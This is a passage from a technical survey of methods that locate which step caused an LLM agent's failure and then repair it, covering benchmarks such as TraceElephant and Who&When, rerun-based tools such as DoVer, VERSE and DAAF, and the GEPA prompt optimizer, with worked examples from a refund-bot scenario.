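TraceElephant (2026) contains about 220 naturally occurring failures from three agent systems. It labels the component responsible for each failure and the earliest point at which the failure became inevitable. That point can come after the first error, because an agent that goes wrong at step 5 may still be able to recover until step 12. TraceElephant also records the context each agent received when it acted. For the shop, such a record would show that the old policy was in the model's input, which a plain log of the conversation might omit. According to Zheng and colleagues, the TraceElephant experiments showed that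 complete records can substantially improve attribution.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small text ranker on labelled failures and used it to find 27.1% of the failure-causing steps in TraceElephant. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, report that a method called SOAP scored higher on traces from two of TraceElephant's three systems, even though they discarded the extra context. Each of those two test sets had fewer than 50 traces.

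| Benchmark | Best exact-step accuracy among these studies | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated systems | 52.4% | GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted |
| Who&When, hand-crafted system | 39.3% | Claude Opus 4.8, prompted |
| TraceElephant, all three systems | 27.1% | RecordRoute |
| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent traces | 42.6% | SOAP |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One traces | 30.4% | SOAP |
| LongRCA Bench, all traces | 24.1% | RCTA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
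| LongRCA Bench, 200 traces | 31.5% | RCTA with Kimi K3 |

The table shows that an unaided post-mortem agent working on long traces will probably name the wrong step more often than the right one. The results can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies use different models, test splits and amounts of labelled data.

### How the main methods work

RCTA elaborates on the prompting strategies in Who&When and, like them, needs no training. It divides the trace into segments, has a model summarize each one, and uses the summaries to pick out suspicious steps. It then retrieves the original text of those steps, because the summaries may have left out important details. Next it looks for an earlier message in which one agent instructed another, and checks whether the error was already in the instruction or arose while the agent carried it out. Removing any one of these parts lowered accuracy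 in the team's tests, but none of the drops was statistically reliable, so it isn't clear which parts improve accuracy. The comparison with other methods also didn't control for the number of tokens each one used.

**Training on manufactured labels.** A model could learn attribution from examples, but labeling them by hand takes 27 minutes per trace. AgenTracer (2025) instead generates labels by replaying failed runs and by inserting faults into runs that had been going well. If a replay succeeds after one step is corrected, that step is a candidate for the decisive one. When a fault is inserted, its location is already known. AgenTracer then uses reinforcement learning to train a language model on the resulting failures.

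Injected faults may be easier to find than natural ones, however. Duan and colleagues' ranker, RecordRoute, found 90.9% of the faulty steps in Who&When Pro, a large collection of failures made by injecting faults, but only 27.1% in TraceElephant. Part of the gap comes from length, since traces average about six records in Who&When Pro and about 27 in TraceElephant. But the ranker still found 86.8% of the injected faults after the researchers removed the task descriptions and masked the content words, so it may have learned to recognize how injected faults are written. On agent frameworks absent from its training data, it found 49.0% of the faults, about the same as the 49.4% found by always blaming the last step. AgenTracer is a different method, but any method trained on injected faults needs to be checked for the same problem.

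**Comparing successful and failed runs.** Spectrum-based fault localization comes from conventional software testing. It runs a program many times and ranks each piece of code by how strongly its use is associated with failure. One common formula, called Ochiai, gives an action *a* the score

*S*(*a*) = *f*ₐ / √(*F* × (*f*ₐ + *p*ₐ)),

where *F* is the number of failed runs, and *f*ₐ and *p*ₐ are the numbers of failed and successful runs that contain the action. In 2025, Ge, Xie and colleagues applied spectrum analysis to multi-agent systems in *Who Is Introducing the Failure?*

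The score ranks actions common to all runs below those concentrated in failed runs, but it can rank a symptom above the cause because it measures association. Suppose that an agent attempts the same research task 20 times and fails ten times because of an incomplete price table. Every run opens a search page, so that action scores 10/√(10 × 20) = 0.71. Nine failed runs and one successful run rely on the table, which scores 9/√(10 × 10) = 0.90. But nine failed runs and no successful ones search for the months missing from the table, and that search scores higher than the table itself, at 9/√(10 × 9) = 0.95.

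The method also needs some successful runs for comparison. Like anomaly alerts, it would miss the shop's selection rule, because the rule behaves the same way in every run.

Yeh and colleagues' OAT learns only from successful runs, so it needs no labelled failures. They collected 103 successful traces from MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, and trained on about 80% of them. A language model converts each step into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the step's content in context. A small network then learns how these vectors change over a successful run. The network is a neural controlled differential equation, which models a continuously changing state and adjusts it as each new step arrives.

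OAT reconstructs each step of a failed trace as it would expect the step to look in a successful run. The step's anomaly score is *e*ₜ = ‖*h*ₜ − *ĥ*ₜ‖², the squared distance between its actual vector *h*ₜ and the reconstruction *ĥ*ₜ. OAT flags steps that score above the 80th percentile of steps in held-out successful runs. This cutoff is fairly generous, since about one in five steps in a successful run would also exceed it.

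Yeh and colleagues measured OAT with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged steps that were real errors) and recall (the share of real errors that OAT flagged). On failed MCP-Atlas traces, OAT scored 0.435, compared with 0.212 for GPT-4o and 0.181 for GPT-5, which is the source of the reported gain of more than 20 points. But both prompted models were a weak comparison, since they scored below the 0.255 achieved by picking one step at random. Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detector that looks at each step separately, scored 0.411. Most of OAT's advantage over the prompted models therefore seems to come from learning what successful steps look like and flagging several candidates, and only a little from modelling how a run develops. On Who&When, without retraining, OAT scored between 0.21 and 0.23, compared with 0.15 for both GPT models.

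The reported speed-up of 200 to 5,000 times also depends on leaving out the time needed to compute the step vectors. OAT took 7 milliseconds per MCP-Atlas trace, compared with 4.2 seconds for GPT-4o and 39.6 seconds for GPT-5. The vectors are left out on the grounds that the task agent's own model produces them anyway, but a team that uses a model through an API can't access them and must run a second model over the trace. That takes about a second on two high-end processors, which reduces the speed-up to between 4 and 35 times.

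### Telling the cause from its symptoms

A method that scores each step separately tends to pick a step after the actual mistake, because the damage is often more visible than the mistake. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this *downstream contamination*. A plausible but wrong tool argument may go unnoticed, while the error messages and failed retries that follow are obvious. In one Who&When trace, a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spends later steps on recovery attempts that also go wrong.

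The SOAP method tries to trace errors in later steps back to the earlier steps that caused them. It first gives each step an error score, *S*, based on how much its vector differs from patterns common in a collection of failed runs. It then uses the language model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the text draws on earlier parts. If a later step *t* draws heavily on an earlier step *i*, some of *t*'s error score counts against *i*. The final score is *S*(*i*) + γ*B*(*i*), where *B*(*i*) is the average error score of the later steps, weighted by how much they rely on step *i*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

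With the model Qwen3.5-9B, passing blame back to earlier steps raised exact-step accuracy on Who&When's generated systems from 39.2% to 47.6%. The best rule that simply favoured earlier steps reached 40.7%, and choosing the earliest of the five most suspicious steps reduced accuracy to 21.2%. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also ran OAT on the same task, where it found only 16.7% of the exact steps, but OAT was designed for the easier task of flagging sets of steps. SOAP builds its collection of failures without step labels, though the researchers used labels on a fifth of the traces to choose its settings.

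FlowFixer, which Ma and colleagues built for low-code workflows, takes a simpler approach. It generates checks for each component, such as whether a travel plan stays within the budget, and gives a component a higher suspicion score the more checks it fails and the earlier it comes in the workflow. Position matters because an early component can affect more of what follows. The method depends on having the right checks. For the shop, a check that the policy was in force on the order date would expose step 2, but someone or something would have to come up with that check.

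### Reading the answer from a model's activations

When a language model's output identifies the wrong step, its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, may still contain information about the right one. Zheng and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with *probes*, simple classifiers that take activations as input.

They ran Who&When traces through seven openly available models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the activations at each step's last token, at two points in every layer. A probe assigns each step the score *s*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*, where *x* is the standardized activation vector and *w* and *b* are learned from labelled traces. Training pushes the score up for the labelled step and down for the rest. For a new trace, the step with the highest score is the prediction.

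| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | Best prompting strategy | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated systems | 14.3% | 47.6% | 30.2% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted system | 7.1% | 28.6% | 10.7% |

The proposed remedy, *grafting*, is meant to get this information into the model's answer by using attention heads, the units that determine which earlier parts of the text the model draws on. The researchers first use labelled traces to find "locator" heads, which tend to attend most to the faulty step, and then "writer" heads, which contribute most to the step number the model gives. On a new trace, the method picks a step by a vote among the locator heads and adds a signal to the writer heads that pushes the answer towards that step. Grafting requires labelled examples beforehand and access to the model's internals, but no labels for the new trace.

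Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models represent the answer internally but do not output it. However, the probes learned from labelled examples of the task and the prompted models did not, so a probe may be assembling the answer from clues that the model never combines. Grafting is better evidence because it works through the model's own attention, but it closes only part of the gap in the table above. Duan and colleagues found that always blaming the first step is right only 16% of the time on the generated systems, so grafting isn't merely exploiting the position of mistakes in short traces.

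It is also unclear whether strong models have the same gap. The larger commercial models in the study scored between 43% and 52% on the generated systems when asked directly, but the researchers could not probe them because their activations are not public.

### Classifying failures and coping with long traces in Strands Evals

Benchmarks ask for one step, but a developer looking at a bad run often faces a list of failures and needs to know which to fix. Strands Agents, an open-source project from Amazon Web Services, offers a root-cause analyser in its evaluation toolkit, Strands Evals. A language model assigns each detected failure to one of these classes:

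- A *primary* failure is an original source of trouble, independent of the others.
- A *secondary* failure is a direct consequence of a primary one.
- A *tertiary* failure follows from a secondary one.
- An *unclear* failure is one for which the trace does not provide enough context.

The analyser also reports where the cause arose, how far the damage spread, and whether the repair belongs in the system prompt, a tool description or elsewhere. The documentation recommends fixing primary failures first, since this often removes the secondary failures too. In the refund case, the wrong answer at step 9 would be secondary, and the primary failure at step 2 would need a repair outside the system prompt.

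The analyser first tries to send the whole session to the model, which gives the best results according to the documentation. If the session is too long, the analyser keeps only each failure, the operations that contain it, and up to ten operations beneath it, which typically removes 50% to 90% of the material. If the remainder is still too long, the analyser divides it into windows, examines each one separately, and has a model merge the findings.

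The pruning stage could remove the cause of a failure, because the operation that contains the failure is not always the one that led to it. In the shop example, the policy selection at step 2 and the answer at step 9 might be separate operations under the same conversation. If the detector flagged only step 9, pruning could discard step 2. In the last stage, if a cause and its effect fell in different windows, the analyser could connect them only during the merge. Strands Agents publishes no accuracy figures for the analyser, so it is hard to tell how often either problem occurs.

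### When there is more than one culprit

Most of these scores assume that each failure has one correct attribution. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Yeonjun In and colleagues, introduces MP-Bench (2026), which allows several plausible attributions for the same failure.

People often disagree about which step caused a failure. For LongRCA Bench, Zhang, Feng and colleagues had more than one person label 294 of the traces. Pairs of annotators named the same role 66% of the time but the same step only 40% of the time. In 38% of pairs, the chosen steps were more than 20 apart. If two annotators agreed only when both were right, and made their errors independently, each would pick the right step about 63% of the time. Two experts later settled the disagreements, and the team removed 60 of 1,200 traces for unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak support, so the remaining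 labels are more reliable than any one annotator's. Even so, exact-step accuracy may count a defensible answer as an error because it differs from the official label.

Annotators can disagree because a failure has several real causes or because some of them overlooked something in a trace of 150 steps. Reading the trace is often not enough to tell which, so systems such as DoVer intervene in the run to see whether the proposed correction helps.

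Attributions can also be useful in aggregate when individual ones are unreliable. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues totaled the attributions for Magentic-One, the results from all three prompting strategies correctly showed that the web-browsing agent was most often responsible for failures. A team could use such totals to decide where to focus, as long as the wrong attributions don't all name the same agent.

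For a single failure, it is more realistic to expect a short list of likely steps than one definite answer. On the generated systems in Who&When, RecordRoute's first choice was correct 37% of the time, and its top three included the labelled step 78% of the time. Those traces average fewer than nine steps, so three random choices would include the labelled step 35% of the time. A trace of 150 steps would probably need a longer list, and each extra candidate requires more testing.

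## Testing a diagnosis by changing one thing and running again

A diagnosis based on a trace is still a hypothesis, because several causes can fit the same trace. In the refund example, a post-mortem agent might suspect the policy supplied at step 2, the answer at step 9, or a system prompt that never mentions order dates. Rerunning the task with only one of these changed can help tell them apart.

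A trace can leave a lot of room for disagreement about which step caused a failure. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 29 of the failed runs in Who&When and considered the official label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had dropped one plan and tried another, and each attempt could have its own mistake. In one run, for example, the agents scrolled through a web page and then switched to the site's calendar, and the two approaches went wrong at different points. In five runs, the fault lay between two agents, such as when one gave an impossible instruction and the other responded by clicking on something unrelated. In seven, the researchers saw no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems. GPT-5 chose the labelled step in 53% of the certain cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

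### DoVer: edit a message and resume the run

DoVer, short for "do-then-verify", is a debugging system for teams of agents. It works in four steps:

1. A language model finds the points where the agents made a new plan and cuts the trace there. Each piece contains one attempt at the task.
2. For each attempt, a model names a suspect agent and step and gives a reason. This is the hypothesis.
3. A model turns the hypothesis into a small change, either a corrected instruction to one agent or a revised part of the plan. DoVer edits only messages from the orchestrator, the agent that plans the work and directs the others.
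4. The system restores its saved state from just before the suspect step, substitutes the edited message and lets the agents carry on. It does this three times because the outcome can vary.

A change may bring the agents closer to the answer without getting them there, so DoVer also measures progress. For GAIA tasks, a model condenses the human-written solution that comes with each task into at most five milestones. If the original run reached *A* of *K* milestones and the new run reaches *A*′, the progress is (*A*′ − *A*) / *K*. For example, going from two of five milestones to three is 20% progress.

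DoVer counts a hypothesis as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If fewer succeed but the agents followed the edited message's instructions in at least two reruns, the hypothesis is partially validated if those runs gained about one milestone and refuted if they gained less. Every other result is inconclusive.

Ma and colleagues tested DoVer on two multi-agent systems. They ran Magentic-One on three sets of research tasks and the second system on GSMPlus, a set of mathematics problems. They used GPT-4o for both the task agents and the diagnosis.

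| Tasks | Failed tasks | Attempts tested | Successful reruns | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 26 | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 26 | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, other Level 1 tasks | 26 | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 214 | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

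Refuting a hypothesis stops a team from building on a wrong diagnosis. In one run, agents had to find the arrival time of a particular train. The diagnosing model attributed the failure to the web-browsing agent not finding a data file, although the agent had already opened it. DoVer instructed the agent to open the file, the agent did so, and the run failed again.

Inconclusive results often pointed to a missing ability. In another run, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down only one page. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer's changes solved three tasks that had been inconclusive.

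The recovery rates count reruns of attempts, not tasks, and leave out failures for which the model proposed no change, including 73 of the 214 in mathematics. The model that writes the change also sees the correct answer. Its instructions forbid it to reveal the answer, but knowing it could still help the model steer the agents toward it, and a team in production usually doesn't have the correct answer.

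The main results also lack a control in which the agents resume from the same point without any change. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that critique and try to improve the final answer, and neither recovered any of the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When. This suggests that intervening earlier helps, but the comparison doesn't show how many runs would have recovered by chance. If agents solve a task on 40% of attempts, there is a 35% chance that at least two of three reruns will succeed even when the change does nothing.

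A successful rerun shows that the change was enough to repair the run, but not that the diagnosis was right. A clearer instruction may compensate for a fault somewhere else. In the refund example, an edited message that told the agent to answer "14 days" would repair the run but leave the selection rule broken. A change is a better test of a diagnosis if it corrects the suspected fault and gives the agent no other help.

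### VERSE: shorten the trace, then disturb one step

VERSE, the post-mortem agent that tests its own edits, has tools that diagnose a failure by rerunning the recorded commands. *Replay* reruns them in a fresh copy of the task's environment to see whether the failure recurs. *Perturbation* removes or replaces one step, reruns the rest, and compares the result with a replay that keeps the original step. *Trace minimization* reruns subsets of the steps to find a small set that still produces the same error.

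These replays call no language model, so they take little compute and avoid a large source of random variation, but they cannot show how the task agent would have responded to the change. In the refund example, perturbation could insert the current policy at step 2, but the recorded message at step 9 would still promise 30 days. Testing that diagnosis requires letting the model continue from step 2, as DoVer would.

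Wang and colleagues checked the ideas behind these tools in a separate study of about 300 software-repair tasks, each with one successful and one failed run by the same agent. They replayed the recorded commands, let the agent continue on its own, and then graded the result with the project's tests. A shortened version of a failed trace counted only if it failed exactly the same tests as the original.

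The median failed trace shrank from 129 steps to 8, and the method found an acceptable shorter version for 79% of the 298 failures. One trace of 103 steps had failed 14 tests. The model that proposed the cuts first kept 8 steps and then 12, but each version reproduced only five of those failures. A different set of 12 steps reproduced all 14. Those 12 steps are far easier to inspect than 103, but they didn't necessarily all cause the failures, because the agent was free to continue after the last one and may have repeated some of its original mistakes.

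Wang and colleagues inserted known faults into successful runs to measure how well a model finds the cause of a failure by reading the trace. Only 36% of the 3,868 faults made the run fail. The rate was 44% to 50% for corrupted tool calls, logic and edits, and 7% for faults in the agent's context. So a real error in a trace is often harmless, which is another reason not to assume the first error found caused the failure.

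A language model then read 1,354 of the runs that a fault had caused to fail:

| Inserted fault | Named the exact step | Named it or an adjacent step |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted tool arguments | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Subtly wrong fix | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Malformed tool call | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| Deleted a decisive edit | 4.4% | 87.8% |
| Finished too early | 0% | 100% |
| Duplicated a retry | 0% | 3.7% |
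| All faults | 36.9% | 57.3% |

The model named the faulty step or an adjacent one 57.3% of the time, but its accuracy varied widely by type of fault. When a fault removed something, the model tended to name the message just after the gap, which is close enough for most purposes. It almost never located a duplicated retry. It was much better at naming the kind of fault. Its first choice was correct 62% of the time, and its shortlist of about three included the correct kind 98.7% of the time. On 208 natural failures from another dataset, human annotators had flagged the model's first-choice step only 22.6% of the time, compared with 9.7% for a randomly chosen step.

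Even so, the diagnoses were good enough to act on. Fixing a single step turned 50.3% of the 298 failures into successes, and allowing up to five edits raised this to 67.1%. A fix counted only if it worked twice. But the same agent had solved each of these tasks in another run, so some of the failed runs would probably have succeeded on a second attempt without a fix, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many.

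### Why rereading the trace is not enough

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of rereading in a simple case with two possible causes that need different repairs. Suppose a tool call returned nothing, either because it timed out or because its arguments were wrong. Let λ be the probability, before anyone looks at the evidence, that the call timed out, so 1 − λ is the probability that its arguments were wrong.

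The theorem depends on how far the evidence *overlaps* between the two causes. If *P*₁(*y*) and *P*₂(*y*) are the probabilities of seeing evidence *y* under each cause, the overlap is the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

β = Σ √(*P*₁(*y*) × *P*₂(*y*)),

where the sum runs over everything that the evidence might be. The coefficient is 1 if the evidence is equally likely under both causes and 0 if it always reveals the cause. Suppose that 80% of timeouts leave a long pause in the log, and that 20% of calls with wrong arguments do too. The overlap of this initial evidence is β₀ = √(0.8 × 0.2) + √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8.

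The first part of the theorem gives a lower bound of λ(1 − λ)β₀² on the probability that a post-mortem agent chooses the wrong repair, however it analyzes the same evidence. If both causes are equally likely, λ is 0.5 and the bound is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.16. The best possible rule in this example is to guess "timeout" whenever there is a long pause, and it is wrong 20% of the time. A better model might get closer to that rule than a weaker one, but neither can have a lower error rate without new evidence.

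The second part describes what new evidence can do. If check *j* has an overlap of at most ρⱼ, then after *n* checks the best achievable error is at most

½ × β₀ × ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₙ.

With β₀ = 0.8, one check with an overlap of ρ = 0.5 gives an upper bound of 0.20 on the error rate, and two give 0.10. Because 0.10 is below the floor of 0.16, two such checks are guaranteed to do better than any amount of rereading. A yes-or-no check has an overlap of 0.5 if it gives the right verdict about 93% of the time under either cause. The bound is conservative, since the best rule in this example would be wrong only about 3% of the time after two independent checks of that quality.

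Noisy checks help far less. If a rerun with the proposed repair succeeds 60% of the time when the diagnosis is right and 40% when it is wrong, the overlap is 2 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.98. Lowering the bound to 0.16 would then take 45 reruns. A check that only reanalyses the existing logs has an overlap of 1, so it does not lower the bound at all.

The bound also assumes that the results are used as well as possible, and a real post-mortem agent may misread them. The theorem doesn't help if the true cause is missing from the list. For example, if a firewall had blocked the tool call, even a perfect test for choosing between a timeout and wrong arguments would lead to the wrong repair.

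### DAAF: which item to replace

DoVer and VERSE look for a step in a run, but a developer has to edit something that persists between runs, such as a document, a rule or a line of the system prompt. *DAAF* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) begins with a problem much like the refund example. An agent keeps giving outdated policy information, and a developer could change the document, the selection rule or the instructions.

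Their method, the Detection-Aware Attribution Framework (DAAF), needs a list of editable items, each with a replacement that someone has prepared and checked in advance. It learns from experiments how much each replacement tends to help. Testing the replacements one at a time would miss those that work only in combination, so DAAF averages over the orders in which someone could make them. Let *R*(*S*) be the task's success rate after replacing the set of items *S*. The averaged marginal effect of item *c* is

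φ(*c*) = 𝔼[*R*(*P* ∪ {*c*}) − *R*(*P*)],

where *P* is the set of items replaced before *c* in a random order and 𝔼 is the average over all orders. In game theory this is the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose the shop has two replacements. Item A is a new line in the system prompt that tells the agent to compare the order date with the dates in the policy. Item B is a new selection rule that supplies both policies. With neither, the agent always fails on orders from April, so *R*(none) = 0. With only A, the model still sees only the old policy, so *R*(A) = 0. With only B, the model sees both policies but has no advice on how to choose between them, and *R*(B) = 0.2. With both, *R*(A, B) is 0.8.

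| Order | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 |
| B, then A | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A test of A alone would have dismissed it. The averages give it a share of the credit and still rank B first.

Yuan and colleagues tested DAAF on the Telecom part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers and a program checks the outcome. They prepared replacements for five items: two parts of the prompt, the main policy, a support procedure, and a setting that lets the agent call several tools at once. They then ran 220 training tasks with different combinations of replacements, 5,280 runs in all, and trained a small neural network to predict each item's effect from the request, the trace, and the texts of the item and its replacement. A separate detector uses signs such as tool errors and customer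 feedback to judge whether a run needs repair. For a new trace, DAAF recommends one replacement or no change, or makes no recommendation if the evidence is too weak, all without replaying the run.

The researchers evaluated it on 114 other tasks, of which the unmodified agent had failed 83 and solved 31:

| Method | Correct first choice | Failures recovered | Successes broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun without a change | – | 12.05% | – |
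| Language model chooses from the trace | 40.96% | 35.74% | 19.35% |
| DAAF | 80.72% | 62.65% | 3.23% |

A first choice counted as correct if separate reruns had shown that the replacement repaired the task. Several replacements could qualify, so a random choice would have been right 37.35% of the time, and the language model did barely better. DAAF recovered an average of 52 of the 83 failures and broke one of the 31 successes. When the researchers removed the training on replacement effects but kept the detector, recovery fell to 4.4%, worse than rerunning the agent unchanged.

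The unchanged reruns also affect how to read the last column. Together with the overall success rate that Yuan and colleagues report, they imply that about 27% of the 31 solved tasks failed when the agent tried them again without any edit. A solved task can therefore fail after an edit for reasons unrelated to the edit, and the language model's edits may have caused none of the failures counted in its 19.35%.

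DAAF's main limitation is that it can only choose among replacements someone has already written. In the refund example, it could select a new rule for choosing policies only if a developer had put one on the list. The test was also small, with five items in a single domain. Replacing only the support procedure changed the outcome in 52% of training comparisons, while replacing any one of the other four items did so in about 1% or less. A rule that always replaced the support procedure might have scored well, but Yuan and colleagues don't report that comparison.

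A further test gives stronger evidence that combinations matter. Replacing one part of the prompt after applying DAAF's repair raised recovery from 62.65% to 81.53%, while the same replacement alone had almost no effect. Across all five items, replacements changed the outcome in 11% of comparisons when made alone and 31% when made after others. Some of that rise may be random variation. The tool-calling setting also changed the outcome in 31% of the combined comparisons, but its average effect once the new support procedure was in place was a loss of less than two percentage points.

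### When replay misleads or is impossible

When a replay lets a model continue, the new run may succeed by chance, which can make the change look like a fix. Rerunning the task equally often with and without the change helps guard against this, but a few runs are still weak evidence. Suppose three runs with the change succeed and three without it fail. If the change had no effect and three of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that those three were the runs with the change. A post-mortem agent that tests dozens of diagnoses a day would regularly get such results.

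Many systems cannot be rewound to the middle of a run. Ma and colleagues couldn't use the published Who&When logs, because a list of messages doesn't contain the state needed to resume. They had to rerun the tasks, saving a checkpoint at every step, and adding checkpoints took considerable engineering in both systems they tested. Agents that work at the same time are even harder to rewind, because restoring one also means restoring whatever the others were doing.

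The outside world can also change between the original run and the replay. Several runs in Who&When ended when a content filter rejected a request to the model, and in another a website blocked the agent with a check that visitors are human. If the obstacle is gone by the replay, the run may succeed and the edit will appear to have fixed it. Similarly, if the shop's staff have deleted the old policy since April, every replay will produce "14 days", whatever the post-mortem agent changes. To test the diagnosis, the shop would need a copy of the knowledge base from the day of the conversation.

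Some actions are unsafe to repeat. In the Who&When runs, one agent tried to get help by submitting a post to a website, and another tried to reach a source by email, live chat and telephone. Replaying runs like these three times could send a stranger three messages, or issue three refunds if the run is a support conversation. VERSE avoids this by running software tasks in containers without network access, and τ²-bench has simulated customers. A company could build simulated versions of its own tools, but the test would then depend on how closely they match the real ones. Replaying the tools' recorded responses isn't enough, because a task agent that takes a different path may make requests that have no recorded answer.

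Replay also takes time and money. On its three sets of research tasks, DoVer needed about 700 reruns to examine 73 failed tasks, or nearly ten per task. DAAF does most of its runs in advance, but the number grows with the list of items. With *d* items, *M* sampled orders and *r* repetitions, each training task needs *M* × (*d* + 1) × *r* runs. That came to 24 runs for the five Telecom items and would be 84 for 20 items. The shop could justify the expense more easily for a fault that affects every customer with an April order than for one odd conversation.

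## Choosing what to change and writing the edit

After confirming the cause of a failure, a post-mortem agent still has to choose a repair. DAAF chooses among repairs that a developer has already written, but most agents have to decide what to change and write the edit themselves.

### Choosing the target

The root-cause analyser from Strands Agents assigns each cause one of three fix types:

- A *system prompt fix* suits missing guidelines, faulty patterns of reasoning and other problems with the agent's behaviour.
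- A *tool description fix* suits confusion about a tool's parameters, abilities or limits.
- *Others* covers bugs in a tool's code, errors from outside services and faults in the infrastructure.

The first two types change text that the model reads. The third covers everything else, so a bad document, a bad control-flow rule and a crashing tool all get the same label. The refund fault also belongs to the third type, and only the analyser's written recommendation could point to the selection rule.

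A post-mortem agent that can edit only the prompt might add the line "The refund period is 14 days." Complaints about April orders would stop, and the shop would lose its only evidence that the selection rule is broken. If the same rule is also used to select between two versions of the warranty terms, it will keep supplying the old one, and the next failure will look unrelated. The new line also stores the refund period in a second place. If the shop later extends the period to 21 days, staff will update the policy document and may not know that the system prompt now contradicts it.

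*AutoSaddler* uses a finer list of nine edit types, divided into two groups. *Steering* edits change only text, while *capability* edits change code or settings. Middleware here means the code that controls the run, including reminders that appear just before a tool call.

| Part of the harness | Steering edits | Capability edits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Add a rule, revise a rule | – |
| Tools | Correct a description | Add a tool, change its arguments, fix its code |
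| Middleware | Insert a reminder before a tool call | Change run settings, change the agent's loop |

When the researchers removed the list and let the post-mortem agent edit freely, it strongly preferred text, making steering edits 91.5% of the time. Yet in the full system, steering and capability edits fixed failures at similar rates (58% and 55%), and steering edits caused regressions about twice as often (17% against 8%). One likely reason is that a rule in the system prompt reaches every conversation, while a repaired tool affects only the runs that use it. Timing may also contribute, because AutoSaddler makes capability edits first, when the harness still has obvious gaps, and steering edits later.

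When several agents work together, a rule can go into one agent's prompt or into all of them. *CEPO* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) splits the text into a shared prompt about coordination and an individual prompt for each agent's own work. On a system that answers questions about long documents, an ordinary prompt optimizer raised accuracy from 54.1% to 57.9%. Splitting the prompts raised it to 58.6%, and also telling the optimizer which kinds of rules belonged in the shared and individual prompts raised it to 61.0%. Most of the gain over the ordinary optimizer therefore came from this guidance.

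### GEPA: reflecting on traces and keeping several candidates

Researchers often compare newer systems with GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (*GEPA*, 2025) designed for systems with one or more prompts. GEPA edits only those prompts. The developer supplies starting prompts, training tasks, a scoring function and a limit on the number of runs. The scoring function can return text along with the score, such as the error messages from a failed compilation.

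GEPA divides the training tasks into a feedback set, which it learns from, and a Pareto set, which it uses to compare candidates. A candidate is a complete set of prompts for the system. GEPA then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a candidate and one of that candidate's prompts to change.
2. It runs the candidate on a small batch of feedback tasks and keeps the traces.
3. It shows a language model the current prompt, the traces, the scores and any written feedback. The model reflects in words on what went right or wrong and writes a new version of the prompt.
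4. It runs the changed candidate on the same batch. If the average score rises, GEPA adds the candidate to the pool and scores it on every task in the Pareto set.

When the runs are used up, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the Pareto set.

GEPA keeps each candidate that has the best score on at least one task, including ties, because an optimizer that always built on the best candidate so far could get stuck refining one idea. It then drops any candidate that another one *dominates*, meaning that the other does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. GEPA picks surviving candidate *k* to build on with probability *f*ₖ / Σ*f*ⱼ, where *f*ₖ is the number of tasks on which *k* has the best score and the sum runs over all the survivors.

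Suppose the shop has three candidate prompts and four test conversations:

| Candidate | Refund | Cancellation | New address | Damaged item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | solved | solved | solved | failed |
| B | failed | failed | solved | solved |
| C | failed | failed | solved | failed |

GEPA drops C because A dominates it, even though C ties for the best score on the address change. A is best or joint best on three tasks and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. An optimizer that always chose A would never build on whatever B's prompt gets right about damaged items.

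Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on four benchmarks. GEPA improved on the starting prompts by 12.4 points on average. The same loop gained 6.1 points when it always built on the best candidate, and 5.1 points when it kept the top four candidates in a beam search like ProTeGi's.

They also compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. GRPO had a budget of 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA's averaged about 3,900.

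| Qwen3 8B, July 2025 | Average of six benchmarks | AIME 2025 | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2% | 27.3% | 36.9% |
| GRPO | 48.9% | 38.0% | 35.9% |
| GEPA | 54.9% | 32.0% | 38.6% |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on every benchmark except AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, out of six in total. The headline claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO matches the result on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. That prompt scored only 1.7 points higher than the original.

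The comparison covers one small model and one training budget, so it doesn't settle whether editing prompts beats reinforcement learning in general. GRPO also trained only a small set of added weights, though Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result when it trained the whole model.

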